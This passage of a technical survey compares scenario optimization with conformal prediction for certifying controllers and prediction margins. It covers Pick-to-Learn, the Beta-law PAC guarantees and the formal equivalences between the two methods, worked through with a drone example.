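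Ordinary network training lacks this property. If the engineer adds a flight that the network already handles well, the gradients change, and so do all the weights. Strictly speaking, every flight helps determine the result, so s = N and the bound is 1.

### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti got around this in 2023 with an algorithm called Pick-to-Learn, which wraps a loop around any training procedure:

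1. Start with an empty training set T and some initial controller.
2. Run the current controller on every scenario outside T, and stop if it meets the requirement in all of them.
3. Otherwise, move the scenario with the worst violation into T, retrain on T, and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, the final controller satisfies V ≤ ε(|T|) with confidence 1 − β, where |T| is the number of scenarios in T and ε is the function defined above. This holds because T is a stable group that reproduces the decision. If we delete any scenarios that never entered T and rerun the loop, the worst scenario in each round is still available, so the loop picks it again, trains the same controllers in the same order and stops at the same point.

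The training step can use any procedure, as long as the scenarios in T and their order determine the outcome. It may start from the previous round's weights and stop well short of an optimum. A bad training procedure tends to need many rounds and end with a large T, which makes the certificate weak but still correct. Campi and colleagues call this independence the separation principle, meaning that wrong prior beliefs can lead to a poor design without invalidating its assessment.

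For the drone, the certificate covers one specific network flying in closed loop. The probability that the drone comes within 20 cm of an obstacle in a fresh scenario is at most ε(|T|). Each new controller has to be run on the same scenarios, so a scenario must be a starting position and a record of gusts that a simulator can replay. A real flight under an earlier controller doesn't show how the new one would have flown in the same gusts.

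Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method on reachable sets, which are regions that should contain a system's final state. Their system was the Duffing oscillator, a two-state nonlinear oscillator, with a random starting point. They used N = 2,000 final states, 200 of them to build an initial set, and β = 0.01. The certified probability of landing outside the set averaged 3.4% over 20,000 repetitions. By the equation for ε(s), that corresponds to 36 or 37 picked points out of the remaining 1,800. The median area of the set was 0.362, compared with 0.410 for conformal calibration and 0.406 for a separate test set at the same certified level. Both of those methods used the best of nine ways to split the data. This is one two-dimensional example run by the method's own developers, but a plausible cause of the gain is that the other two methods don't use all the data to shape the set.

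A second experiment resembles the running example. A simulated aerial vehicle with six state variables had to reach a goal through gusts without entering unsafe regions. From 50 disturbance sequences, Pick-to-Learn certified a success probability above 64% on average, compared with 38% for a method that first builds a guaranteed model of the system. Both figures are too low to satisfy an aviation authority. The initial controller used one sequence. With the other 49 and the experiment's β of 0.008, the certificate could not have exceeded about 87%, even if the loop had stopped immediately. Paccagnan and colleagues also picked failing sequences by an arbitrary ordering instead of by severity, and they see room for better rules.

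They also trained a neural network to steer two simulated robots through a narrow opening and certified an upper bound on the probability that the cost of a run exceeds a fixed threshold. The bounds are informative but not tight. In a simpler benchmark with 128 samples, the average certified bound was 29.4%, while the actual violation probability was 16.4%.

In the extended version, the engineer can stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds, even if the controller still fails some scenarios outside T. The certificate is then ε evaluated at the number of scenarios in T plus the number of those failures, just as violated scenarios count under relaxation.

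### Networks that act as proofs

One can also freeze the controller and train a second network to serve as a safety argument. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, learn a function B of the state that is at most zero wherever the system may start and positive wherever it is unsafe. Along a trajectory of T₀ steps, B may rise at each step by less than

$$\frac{1}{T_0}\Big(\inf_{\text{unsafe}}B-\sup_{\text{start}}B\Big).$$

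Over T₀ steps these increases add up to less than the gap between the start region and the unsafe region, so a trajectory that obeys the rule cannot become unsafe.

When the system's equations are unknown, nobody can check the rule on every trajectory. Rickard and colleagues check it on N sampled trajectories and bound the probability that a new one breaks it. The bound uses the size of a compression set that their algorithm builds during training. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) describes a similar algorithm, which first trains the network on the conditions that need no data and then looks for trajectories with a higher loss than any in the compression set. Rickard and colleagues contrast their bound with earlier guarantees for neural certificates that scale exponentially with the dimension of the sampled space.

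### Checking a requirement the design ignored

After training the drone's controller for a 20 cm clearance, the engineer may want to know how often the drone comes within 30 cm. Carè and colleagues show that the engineer can answer this from the design data, without a new test, in work that extends their conference paper *Post-Design Verification in the Scenario Approach* (2025). The engineer takes the group of scenarios that reproduces the design, adds every other scenario in which the design fails the new requirement, and evaluates ε at the total. The proof again attaches a failure count to the decision, so that the three conditions hold for both requirements together.

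Their example is a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft with seven uncertain parameters. The convex program has 18 variables, and with N = 2,000 and β = 10⁻⁷ the theorem based on d would give about 2.4%. Four scenarios turned out to determine the solution, for a certified violation probability of 1.53%. The design came with a guaranteed cost of 12.04, which Carè and colleagues considered rather large. They asked how often the cost would exceed 80% of that value, 9.63. A slightly stricter condition that implies the lower cost failed in 71 of the scenarios. With the original four, the count is at most 75, and the bound is 6.94%. (Both percentages match the upper end of a two-sided bound that the paper also derives; the one-sided equation gives slightly lower values.)

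The two-sided bound requires non-degeneracy and, in its simplest form, a new condition stricter than the old one. The engineer can use it to see how pessimistic the certificate might be. The engineer can bound the whole distribution of the cost by choosing many cost levels in advance and adding up their β's. Carè and colleagues did this for 100 levels, with β = 10⁻⁷ for each.

The same technique helps when the real requirement is too difficult to optimize directly. The engineer designs for an easier substitute, then counts how often the controller violates the real requirement.

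### The cost of counting and of waiting

Finding s exactly can require solving the program again for every combination of scenarios, which is infeasible for large N. Garatti and Campi suggest a faster procedure that removes the satisfied scenarios one at a time, solves the program again after each removal, and restores a scenario only if x changes. The scenarios left at the end may outnumber the smallest group, but ε(s) increases with s, so an overcount weakens the certificate but does not invalidate it. The procedure still takes up to N further solutions, each of which must be globally optimal in a non-convex problem. The counts in the table above come from this procedure. Pick-to-Learn produces its count without extra computation, but it retrains once for every scenario it picks. A variant that adds several scenarios per round has similar guarantees.

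The engineer also can't calculate ε before collecting data. With 1,650 flights and β = 10⁻⁵, ε(0) is about 0.85% and ε(1) is 1.04%, so the engineer can meet a 1% target only if the initial controller passes every flight and the loop never picks one. If ε is too high, the engineer can collect more flights or try another network architecture, but has to add up the β's of all the attempts, including the failed ones. Dietrich and colleagues left non-convex, relaxed and post-design scenario methods out of their comparison with conformal prediction because these methods give ε only after the data are collected, whereas the user of a conformal method sets the error level before looking at the calibration data.

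## Split conformal calibration: choosing a threshold from held-out scores

Split conformal calibration requires only one training run, whereas Pick-to-Learn retrains the controller every time it picks a scenario. One run is enough because the method certifies something narrower, the size of a trained model's errors. The engineer trains the drone's dynamics model by any method, then uses fresh rollouts to find a threshold q that the model's error will rarely exceed. The guarantee does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

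### From rollouts to a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set N rollouts aside and train the model on the others.
2. Freeze the model and choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a rollout disagrees with the model's prediction.
3. Compute the score of each held-out rollout.
4. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the j-th as the threshold q, where j = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

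For the drone, the score is the largest prediction error over the T time steps of the horizon,

$$S_i=\max_{t=1,\dots,T}\lVert p_t(\delta_i)-\hat p_t(\delta_i)\rVert ,$$

where p_t is the drone's actual position at time t and p̂_t is the predicted one. With N = 999 and α = 0.05, j is 950, which leaves r = N − j = 49 scores above the threshold. If the 950th score is 15 cm, the engineer draws a tube of radius 15 cm around each predicted path. V is now the probability that a new flight leaves its tube at any time during the horizon.

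Taking the maximum turns many errors into one score, so a single threshold covers all of them together. Lindemann and colleagues used this approach in a simulation of a robot that must visit two places whose locations it knows only from noisy sensors. Their score was the larger of the two location errors. They repeated the calibration 500 times at α = 0.05, each time with a new sample and one new test case. The test score stayed within the threshold in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of repetitions for samples of 100, 500 and 1,000, respectively. These rates match the guaranteed 95% to within the noise of 500 trials.

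If the sample is too small, j is larger than N and the procedure returns an infinite threshold, which is valid but useless. A finite threshold requires N ≥ (1 − α)/α, which means at least 19 rollouts for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01.

The engineer has to hold out the calibration rollouts because a flexible model fits its training data more closely than new data, so scores from the training rollouts would be too low. If a network had memorized its training flights, calibrating on them would give q = 0. A milder form of this bias arises when the engineer uses the held-out rollouts to decide when to stop training or which of several networks to keep. The training data can come from any source, even a simulator or an older drone. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that they only need to be independent of the calibration and test rollouts, which must be exchangeable with one another.

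Any score gives a valid threshold, but a poor score can make the tube too wide to be useful. Suppose the model predicts calm flights to within a few centimeters and does much worse in gusts. A single q in centimeters gives both kinds of flight the same margin. The engineer can instead divide each error by an estimate of its typical size, learned from the training rollouts, and multiply q by that estimate when planning a new flight. Another option, from Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), is to calibrate each category of data separately. The drone would then have one threshold for calm flights and one for gusty flights, each with its own guarantee. Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 calibration points in a typical category.

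### The rank argument

Let S_{N+1} be the score of a new rollout, and assume for now that no two scores are equal. If S_{N+1} is above q, at least j of the other scores lie below it, so its rank among all N + 1 scores is at least j + 1. If it is below q, at most j − 1 scores lie below it, and its rank is at most j. The new score therefore stays within the threshold exactly when it is among the j smallest of all N + 1. Since the N + 1 rollouts are exchangeable and the model is frozen, every rank is equally likely, and

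$$P\{S_{N+1}\le q\}=\frac{j}{N+1}\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The probability of the opposite event, S_{N+1} > q, is the average of V over calibration samples, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\frac{r+1}{N+1}\le\alpha .$$

Rounding j up adds less than 1/(N + 1) to the coverage, so the threshold is hardly wasteful when N is large.

Using N + 1 rather than N in the formula for j matters most in small samples. With N = 20 and α = 0.05, the formula gives the 20th score, and the average violation probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. Using N would give the 19th score, which has exactly 5% of the calibration scores above it but an average violation probability of 2/21, or 9.5%.

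### Full conformal prediction

A drawback of holding out rollouts is that the model never learns from them. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using all the data for both training and calibration. To test whether a candidate outcome belongs in the prediction set, the engineer adds it to the N data points, trains the model on all N + 1, and recomputes all N + 1 scores with that model. The candidate stays in the set if its score is among the j smallest. The engineer repeats this test for every possible outcome, retraining the model each time.

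Suppose three flights landed 10, 12 and 17 cm past a mark, and the model predicts the average of its data. With α = 0.25, j is 3, so a candidate stays unless its error is the largest of the four. Adding a candidate of 25 cm moves the average to 16 cm. The candidate's error is 9 cm and the others are 6, 4 and 1 cm, so the engineer rejects it. A candidate of 18 cm moves the average to 14.25 cm, and its error of 3.75 cm is smaller than the first flight's error of 4.25 cm, so it stays. Testing every candidate this way gives the interval from 5 to 19 cm. Each candidate changes the model and therefore all the scores, whereas in the split method the calibration scores and the threshold stay fixed.

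The rank argument still applies. When the candidate is the true outcome, the new point has gone through training just like the others, so the N + 1 scores are exchangeable, provided the training procedure does not depend on the order of the data. The models trained on wrong candidates do not affect the coverage probability, but the engineer still has to train them.

For the drone, a candidate is an entire flight path, and the engineer can't retrain a neural network for every possible path. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, mention shortcuts for special models such as the lasso, a form of linear regression. For other models, the engineer can only test a fine grid of candidates.

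As noted earlier, full conformal prediction also lacks a general PAC guarantee, because V can be close to 1 in nearly a fraction α of all samples. Bian and Barber proved that for any distribution with continuously varying inputs, there is a training algorithm for which

$$P\Big\{V\ge 1-\frac{1}{N^2}\Big\}\ge\alpha-6\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}} .$$

At α = 0.05, the right-hand side is positive only above roughly 174,000 data points, so the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that moderate samples are dangerous. However, Bian and Barber found highly variable coverage in simulations with unstable algorithms, whose predictions change a lot when the data change a little. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that the problem goes away with a stable algorithm.

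Vovk saw no such problem when he compared the two methods using a nearest-neighbor classifier on images of handwritten digits. Over 100 repetitions at α = 0.05, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.95 percentage points for the split method and 0.96 for the full method.

### The distribution of V

For the split method, the exact distribution of V follows from a short calculation. Let the scores be i.i.d. with a continuous distribution function F, and define U_i = 1 − F(S_i), the probability that a fresh score exceeds S_i. Each U_i is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The threshold q is the (r + 1)-th largest score, so V = 1 − F(q) is the (r + 1)-th smallest of the U_i. The m-th smallest of N uniform numbers follows the Beta(m, N − m + 1) distribution, and therefore

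$$V\sim\mathrm{Beta}(r+1,\,N-r),\qquad P^N\{V>\varepsilon\}=\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The result does not depend on F, so the engineer does not need to know the distribution of the errors or how good the model is. A bad model gives a large q but does not change the distribution of V.

Vovk established this PAC guarantee for split conformal prediction in 2012 and named it training-conditional validity. He notes that it follows from the theory of tolerance regions, which Wilks began in 1941 and Scheffé and Tukey extended in 1945. O'Sullivan and colleagues derive the same law by treating the threshold as the solution of a scenario program with one variable.

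Vovk's experiments with a spam filter agree with the law. He calibrated on 999 emails at α = 0.05, tested on another 1,000, and repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. The Beta(50, 950) distribution has a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. Testing on only 1,000 emails adds about the same amount of noise, so the measured error rate should have a standard deviation of 0.98 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.00 points.

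### From an average to a PAC guarantee

Suppose the engineer has 19 calibration rollouts and sets α = 0.05. The threshold is then the largest score, and V averages exactly 0.05 across calibrations. But V is at most 0.05 with probability only 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%, and it is above 0.10 in 13.5% of calibrations. Because there is no higher score to use as the threshold, 19 rollouts can't give more than about 62% confidence that V is at most ε = 0.05.

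A larger sample keeps V closer to its average but does not raise the confidence that V is below that average. With N = 999, the threshold is the 950th score and V averages 0.05, the target, so the probability that V is at most 0.05 is only about 52%. The overshoots are small, so the engineer could keep the 950th score and claim, with 99% confidence, that V is at most about 0.067.

If the requirement is V ≤ 0.05 with 99% confidence, the engineer has to choose a higher score from the sorted list as the threshold. To find it, the engineer takes the largest r for which the binomial sum at ε = 0.05 is at most β = 0.01. For N = 999, r = 34, so the threshold is the 965th score. The ordinary procedure gives the same threshold with α = 0.035.

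Vovk also gives two simpler corrections that avoid the binomial sum. The first, based on Hoeffding's inequality, sets

$$\alpha=\varepsilon-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}} .$$

The second is sharper for small ε and uses the largest α that satisfies

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\ln(1/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{N}\le\varepsilon .$$

For N = 999, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the four choices compare as follows:

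| Rule | Score used as threshold | Scores above it | Average V | Confidence that V ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual marginal rule | 950th | 49 | 5.0% | 52% |
| Exact binomial correction | 965th | 34 | 3.5% | 99.05% |
| Sharper shortcut | 975th | 24 | 2.5% | over 99.99% |
| Hoeffding shortcut | 999th | 0 | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

With the Hoeffding shortcut, the worst calibration flight determines the width of every tube. A computer can evaluate the binomial sum almost instantly, so there is little reason to use the shortcut. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues nevertheless present the Hoeffding version as the default way to strengthen the marginal guarantees, so published margins may be wider than necessary.

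The engineer has to fix α and ε before seeing the calibration scores, just as they have to fix r before discarding scenarios. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found that earlier work on neural controllers violated this condition.

### Ties and dependent rollouts

Scores can tie, for instance when a tracking system rounds positions to the nearest centimeter, but the guarantees still hold as upper bounds. We can show this by attaching an independent random number to every rollout and using it only to order equal scores. With the ties broken, the probability that a new rollout ranks above the threshold follows the Beta law exactly. A rollout ranked above the threshold may have a score equal to q, which does not count as a violation, so V is at most this probability. The average of V is therefore at most (r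 + 1)/(N + 1), and the binomial sum is an upper bound on P(V > ε).

With many ties, V can be far below α and the prediction set needlessly large. A pass/fail score is the extreme case, because a threshold equal to "fail" excludes nothing. Counting some ties as violations at random can bring the average of V back up to exactly α, but it can also break the PAC guarantee. In Vovk's example, every data point has the same score, so a single random number decides all the ties together, and V is 0 with probability 1 − α and 1 with probability α.

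The rank argument requires only exchangeable scores, so it can still hold when rollouts are dependent. The Beta law requires i.i.d. scores. In the earlier example with shuffled gust profiles, the marginal guarantee held, but V was always 0 or 1, so it could not follow a Beta distribution.

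## The formal links between the two methods

After batch discarding, the violation probability of a fully supported scenario program follows a Beta(r + d, N − r − d + 1) distribution if the later solutions violate every scenario already removed. For a split conformal threshold, the violation probability follows a Beta(r + 1, N − r) distribution, the same formula with d = 1. O'Sullivan and colleagues explained this match by writing calibration as a scenario program with one variable. They also worked in the other direction, from full conformal prediction to scenario programs with any number of variables, but that result gives only the average violation probability.

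### Calibration as a scenario program with one variable

Suppose the drone's engineer has N held-out scores S₁, …, S_N, all different, and chose r before seeing them. Consider the program

$$\min_{q}\; q\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_i\le q,\qquad i=1,\dots,N .$$

The constraint function is g(q, δᵢ) = Sᵢ − q. It is linear in q, so this is a convex scenario program with d = 1. The solution is the largest score. Removing that score lowers the solution, and removing any other score has no effect, so the program always has exactly one support constraint and is fully supported.

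As in the one-dimensional example from Romao and colleagues, batch discarding removes the largest remaining score each time and leaves the (r + 1)-th largest as the solution. Split calibration uses the j-th smallest, with j = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉. These are the same score when r = N − j, and the rest of the vocabulary matches too:

| Scenario program | Split conformal calibration |
|---|---|
| Design x, with d = 1 | Threshold q |
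| Sampled constraint g(q, δᵢ) ≤ 0 | Score Sᵢ within the threshold |
| r discarded scenarios | r scores above the threshold |
| Support constraint of the final program | Score that sets the threshold |
| Violation probability V | One minus coverage |

Each intermediate solution lies below all the scores already removed, which is the condition for equality in the batch theorem. Setting d = 1 therefore gives exactly the Beta(r + 1, N − r) law of split calibration and its mean, (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the program recovers both the PAC and the marginal guarantee. The older discarding theorem of Campi and Garatti gives the same tail, because its coefficient C(r + d − 1, r) equals 1 when d = 1. Their 2011 paper therefore already contained the PAC guarantee that Vovk proved for split conformal predictors a year later. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025), which develops prediction sets shaped as zonotopes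 (a kind of symmetric polytope), writes the conformal threshold as the same one-variable program.

The link requires fixing r before seeing the samples. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that Lin and Bansal, in an earlier attempt to connect the methods, determined r only afterward.

Dietrich and colleagues extend the link to reachable sets and prove that the two methods return the same set. However, their theorem uses one number as both the marginal level α and the PAC tolerance ε, and their equations make this number about 1/(2N ln(1/β)). For N = 1,047 and β = 10⁻⁹ that is 0.0023%, and a finite conformal threshold at that level requires more than 43,000 samples. It is simpler to fix N and r, in which case both methods return the same threshold, with α = (r + 1)/(N + 1) and a separate, usually larger ε from the binomial sum.

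The same mix-up affects one of Dietrich and colleagues' experiments. They used each method to adjust the same ellipsoid around the states of a Duffing oscillator, with 1,047 samples, and got visibly different sets. The conformal rule at α = 0.05 left 51 scores above the threshold. The scenario program discarded only six samples, because its target was V ≤ 0.05 with β = 10⁻⁹. (A closed-form shortcut gave the six; the exact sum allows 15.) Dietrich and colleagues conclude that the scenario program needs fewer samples for a PAC bound, but they compared the methods at different targets. If both methods had left out the same number of samples, the two ellipsoids would have been identical.

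### Tolerance limits and probabilistic scaling

Statisticians had this threshold, called a tolerance limit, long before either field existed. A tolerance limit is a bound, computed from a sample, that should cover a stated proportion of the population. In 1941 Wilks showed how to set one from order statistics for any continuous distribution. The N observations divide the line into N + 1 intervals, called blocks, each holding 1/(N + 1) of the probability on average. A limit at the (r + 1)-th largest observation leaves out the top r + 1 blocks, which accounts for the "+ 1" in the conformal formula.

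Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, graphed the coverage that a sample guarantees at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence, for up to 500 observations and 100 excluded blocks. The graphs are based on the Beta law above, with r + 1 blocks excluded. If the limit is the largest of 500 observations, the coverage is at least 99.08% at 99% confidence. An engineer with 500 held-out rollouts could use the same graphs to calibrate the drone's margin.

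Vovk describes split conformal prediction as a "conditional" version of Wilks's method that trains the model first, then applies Wilks's limits to the scores. In the tolerance-theory terms of *Cross-conformal predictors* (2012), a prediction set with a marginal guarantee is an expectation tolerance region, while one with a PAC guarantee is a tolerance region for a given proportion.

Control engineers reached the same threshold through probabilistic scaling. In *Chance constrained sets approximation*, Mammarella, Mirasierra and colleagues (2021) start with a simple set that approximates the designs satisfying a chance constraint, then rescale it until it has the required guarantee. For the drone, one could draw an ellipse around the planned hovering point and find the smallest factor by which it must be scaled to contain each held-out flight. The (r + 1)-th largest factor gives the final ellipse.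 *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (2023) calls such a value a generalized max and interprets it as the maximum that remains after the largest points are discarded. In conformal terms, the scaling factor is the nonconformity score.

Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues (2024) made this connection explicit for neural networks in *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification*. They shift a trained classifier's output by an adjustable amount and score each image by the shift at which the predicted class flips. This score differs from the usual conformal score only by a constant of one half, which does not change the order of the scores, so the prediction sets are the same. Experiments on six image-classification tasks gave equal results for the two scores.

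### A scenario program as full conformal prediction

The second link starts from a fully supported convex program with any number d of variables. Let x\* be its solution for N scenarios. To decide whether a candidate scenario δ belongs in the conformal set, we add it to the data and solve the program again with all N + 1 scenarios, which gives a new solution x⁺. The scores are the constraint values g(x⁺, δ₁), …, g(x⁺, δ_N) and g(x⁺, δ). With α = d/(N + 1), the candidate stays in the set if more than d of the N + 1 scores, including its own, are at least as large as its own.

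This is full conformal prediction because the candidate helps determine the design used to score it. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that the resulting set contains exactly the scenarios that the original design x\* satisfies.

Suppose first that x\* satisfies δ. Adding δ as a constraint then leaves the solution unchanged, so x⁺ = x\*. The d support constraints of x\* are active, so g equals 0 at each of them, while the candidate's score is at most 0. Counting the candidate's own score, at least d + 1 scores are therefore at least as large as the candidate's, and the candidate stays.

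Now suppose x\* violates δ. Then x⁺ differs from x\*, so δ is a support constraint of the enlarged program and has a score of 0. No score is positive, because x⁺ satisfies all N + 1 scenarios. Only the d active constraints therefore have scores at least as large as δ's, so the conformal prediction set excludes δ.

Full conformal prediction at level α misses a fresh scenario with probability at most α, and here a miss is the same event as a violation. The expected violation probability therefore satisfies E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1), a bound already known from scenario theory.

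The narrowest straight band around 100 data points is an example with d = 3. To test a possible 101st point, the analyst refits the band to all 101 points. Three of them touch its edges, and the test rejects the new point if it is one of those three. By symmetry, this happens with probability 3/101.

The refitting is essential. If the analyst kept the original band and ranked the new point's distance from the center line against those of the 100 fitted points, the split formula with r = 0 would give an average violation probability of 1/101, a third of the true value. This estimate is too low because the fitted points were used to choose the band.

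Checking once whether g(x\*, δ) ≤ 0 gives the same answer as solving the program again, so there is no need to refit, unlike in most uses of full conformal prediction.

The argument also works for larger values of α. At α = (d + m)/(N + 1), the conformal set contains the scenarios whose g(x\*, δ) is no greater than the (d + m)-th largest of the N values at the fitted scenarios. In the band example, α = 10/101 gives a narrower band that has the same center line and extends to the tenth-largest distance from it. Raising α therefore differs from discarding scenarios, which would also allow the center line to move.

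### Ties among active constraints

For simplicity, O'Sullivan and colleagues assume that no two scores are equal. This fails here when d is 2 or more, because all d active constraints have a score of 0. The marginal guarantee still holds because the rule counts scores at least as large as the candidate's. With or without ties, at most d of the N + 1 scenarios can have d or fewer scores at least as large as their own. A new scenario is equally likely to occupy any of the N + 1 positions, so the conformal set misses it with probability at most d/(N + 1).

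The claim that the two sets are equal needs more care, because its proof treats active constraints and support constraints as the same thing. Replacing g by max(g, 0), which records only the size of a violation, leaves the program's feasible designs, solution and support constraints unchanged. But every scenario that x⁺ satisfies now has a score of 0, so all N + 1 scores tie and the conformal set contains everything. The bound on E[V] still holds, but we can no longer prove it with this score.

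The two sets can also differ when the program is not fully supported, as when only two flights fix the hovering circle even though d = 3. A new flight may then stay inside the circle but come closer to its edge than any recorded flight except those two. Only three scores are at least as large as its own, so the conformal set excludes it although the circle contains it. The conformal set is then smaller than the set of satisfied scenarios, but the bound on E[V] still holds. O'Sullivan and colleagues plan to extend their result to such programs by regularization.

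A cruder score avoids both problems. A scenario scores 1 if removing it changes the solution of the enlarged program, and 0 otherwise. If x\* violates a candidate, the candidate and at most d − 1 other scenarios score 1, so the conformal set excludes the candidate. If x\* satisfies the candidate, it scores 0. All N + 1 scores are then at least as large, so the set includes the candidate as long as N ≥ d. The two sets therefore agree for every convex program with a fixed tie-breaking rule, even if it is not fully supported. With this score, the conformal proof restates the older leave-one-out argument, which suggests that the link explains the bound on the average violation probability without strengthening it.

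### A violating scenario is either discarded or determining

Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization: Discarded Constraints and Modular Risk Allocation*, extended the second link to discarding, alongside a rule for combining several certificates. Take any algorithm that discards r scenarios and returns a design satisfying all the others. Suppose that at most ζ of the retained scenarios determine the design, in the sense that removing any single scenario that is neither discarded nor determining leaves the design unchanged. The choice of discarded and determining scenarios must not depend on the order of the data. Then

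$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{r+\zeta}{N+1}.$$

For the proof, add a fresh scenario to the N in the sample and run the algorithm on all N + 1. Suppose the fresh scenario is neither discarded nor determining. Removing it then leaves the design unchanged, so the original N scenarios give the same design as all N + 1. This design satisfies the fresh scenario because the algorithm retained it. A fresh scenario that violates the design from the original N must therefore be discarded or determining in the enlarged sample. At most r + ζ scenarios are discarded or determining, and by symmetry the fresh scenario is one of them with probability at most (r + ζ)/(N + 1).

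For a conformal threshold, one retained score determines the result, so ζ = 1 and the bound is (r + 1)/(N + 1). For a convex program without discarding, the support constraints determine the result, so ζ = d and the bound is d/(N + 1). A fully supported program with batch discarding gives (r + d)/(N + 1). The proof requires only exchangeable scenarios, not convexity. In conformal terms, it treats the discarded scenarios as allowed exceptions from the start. Calafiore regards the result mainly as an interpretation, since scenario theory already had these averages.

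The stability condition rules out some natural ways of discarding. Suppose the engineer wants separate horizontal and vertical margins for the drone's prediction error, with the smallest possible sum, and may discard one flight:

| Flight | Horizontal error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 1 cm |
| B | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| C | 7 cm | 2 cm |
| D | 3 cm | 6 cm |

With only flights A, B and D, the best choice is to discard A, which leaves margins of 3 and 10 cm. Flight C violates the horizontal margin. Once C is added to the data, discarding A would leave margins of 7 and 10 cm, so it is better to discard B, which leaves 10 and 6 cm. Flight C fits inside these margins without touching either one. The proof fails because C violated the earlier design but is neither discarded nor determining in the enlarged sample.

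For removal rules like this one, O'Sullivan and colleagues give an average version of the 2011 bound, with the coefficient C(r + d − 1, r) in front of (r + d)/(N + 1). With r = 1 and d = 2, the coefficient is 2.

### From the average to the full distribution

Both proofs add one fresh scenario, and the probability that the design satisfies it is E[1 − V]. This determines only the average of V. For d above 1, the conformal argument of O'Sullivan and colleagues therefore proves only the marginal guarantee, and the PAC guarantee still requires scenario theory. Calafiore's extension also proves only the marginal guarantee, and Calafiore claims no new tail laws.

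Earlier work had linked scenario programs to sample compression. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, considered procedures in which some d of the N samples always produce a result that agrees with all N. This condition alone gives the loose bound from 2006. If there is always exactly one such group of d samples, the exact binomial sum replaces that bound, because no data set is counted more than once. When they allowed r samples to disagree with the result, the coefficient C(r + d − 1, r) appeared again.

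In *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws*, a later paper from 2026, Calafiore obtains the whole distribution of V by adding M fresh scenarios instead of one. If the scenarios are i.i.d., the design satisfies all M with probability E[(1 − V)ᴹ], and these probabilities for M = 0, 1, 2, … determine the distribution.

He uses the word boundary for the scenarios responsible for a result, such as the support constraints of a fully supported program or the r + 1 largest calibration scores. The boundary must meet two conditions:

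- If we compute a result from part of a data set, it satisfies all the remaining scenarios exactly when that part contains the whole boundary of the full data set.
- Deleting scenarios outside the boundary leaves the boundary unchanged.

Suppose the boundary always has d members. Draw N + M scenarios and compute the design from N of them, chosen at random. The design satisfies the other M exactly when all d boundary members are among the chosen N, so

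$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-V)^M\big]=\frac{\binom{N+M-d}{N-d}}{\binom{N+M}{N}}=\frac{\binom{N}{d}}{\binom{N+M}{d}} .$$

These are the moments of 1 − V when V follows Beta(d, N − d + 1). Replacing d with r + 1 gives the distribution for the conformal threshold, so one proof covers both methods. Calafiore also shows that a unique compression group of fixed size, as in the theorem of Margellos and colleagues, always meets the two conditions. If the boundary's size varies but never exceeds d, the binomial sum is still a valid upper bound.

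This is consistent with Bian and Barber's result that full conformal prediction lacks a general PAC guarantee, because their theorem allows any training algorithm, and most algorithms have no boundary of fixed size.

Exchangeability is enough for one fresh scenario but not for M. The probability of satisfying all M equals (1 − V)ᴹ only if, given the sample, the fresh scenarios are independent draws from P.

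### When a small group of scenarios is not enough

A result that appears to depend on only a few scenarios may still fail the two conditions. Suppose a rule records N wind directions, drawn uniformly at random, and declares every direction safe except those inside the widest gap between neighboring observations. The two observations at the edges of that gap fully describe the result, but the others also matter because removing one can merge two gaps into a new widest gap. For N = 100, the average violation probability is 5.2%, the widest gap's average share of the circle, compared with the 2/(N + 1), or 2.0%, that one might expect from two observations. The widest gap always covers more than 1% of the circle because the 100 gaps add up to the full circle. Calafiore uses this example to show that the Beta bound with two boundary points can fail.

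Even when both conditions hold, the size of the boundary can vary from sample to sample, and the engineer can't just insert the observed size into the Beta formula. Suppose the drone has separate horizontal and vertical margins, each equal to the largest error in 20 rollouts, and the two errors are independent. Usually two different flights set the margins, but with probability 1/20 a single flight sets both. For a boundary of one flight, the Beta formula gives an average violation probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. The true average is 9.3% whether one flight or two set the margins, because the sizes of the largest errors don't depend on which flights produced them. Using the upper limit of two flights gives 2/21, or 9.5%, which is slightly conservative.

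The correct formula for an observed boundary size k also involves the probability p_n(k) that a sample of n scenarios has a boundary of that size:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-V)^M\mid k\big]=\frac{p_{N+M}(k)}{p_N(k)}\cdot\frac{\binom{N}{k}}{\binom{N+M}{k}} .$$

If the first fraction is always 1, the Beta law holds. For the two margins with k = 1 and M = 1, both fractions equal 20/21, and one minus their product gives the 9.3%.

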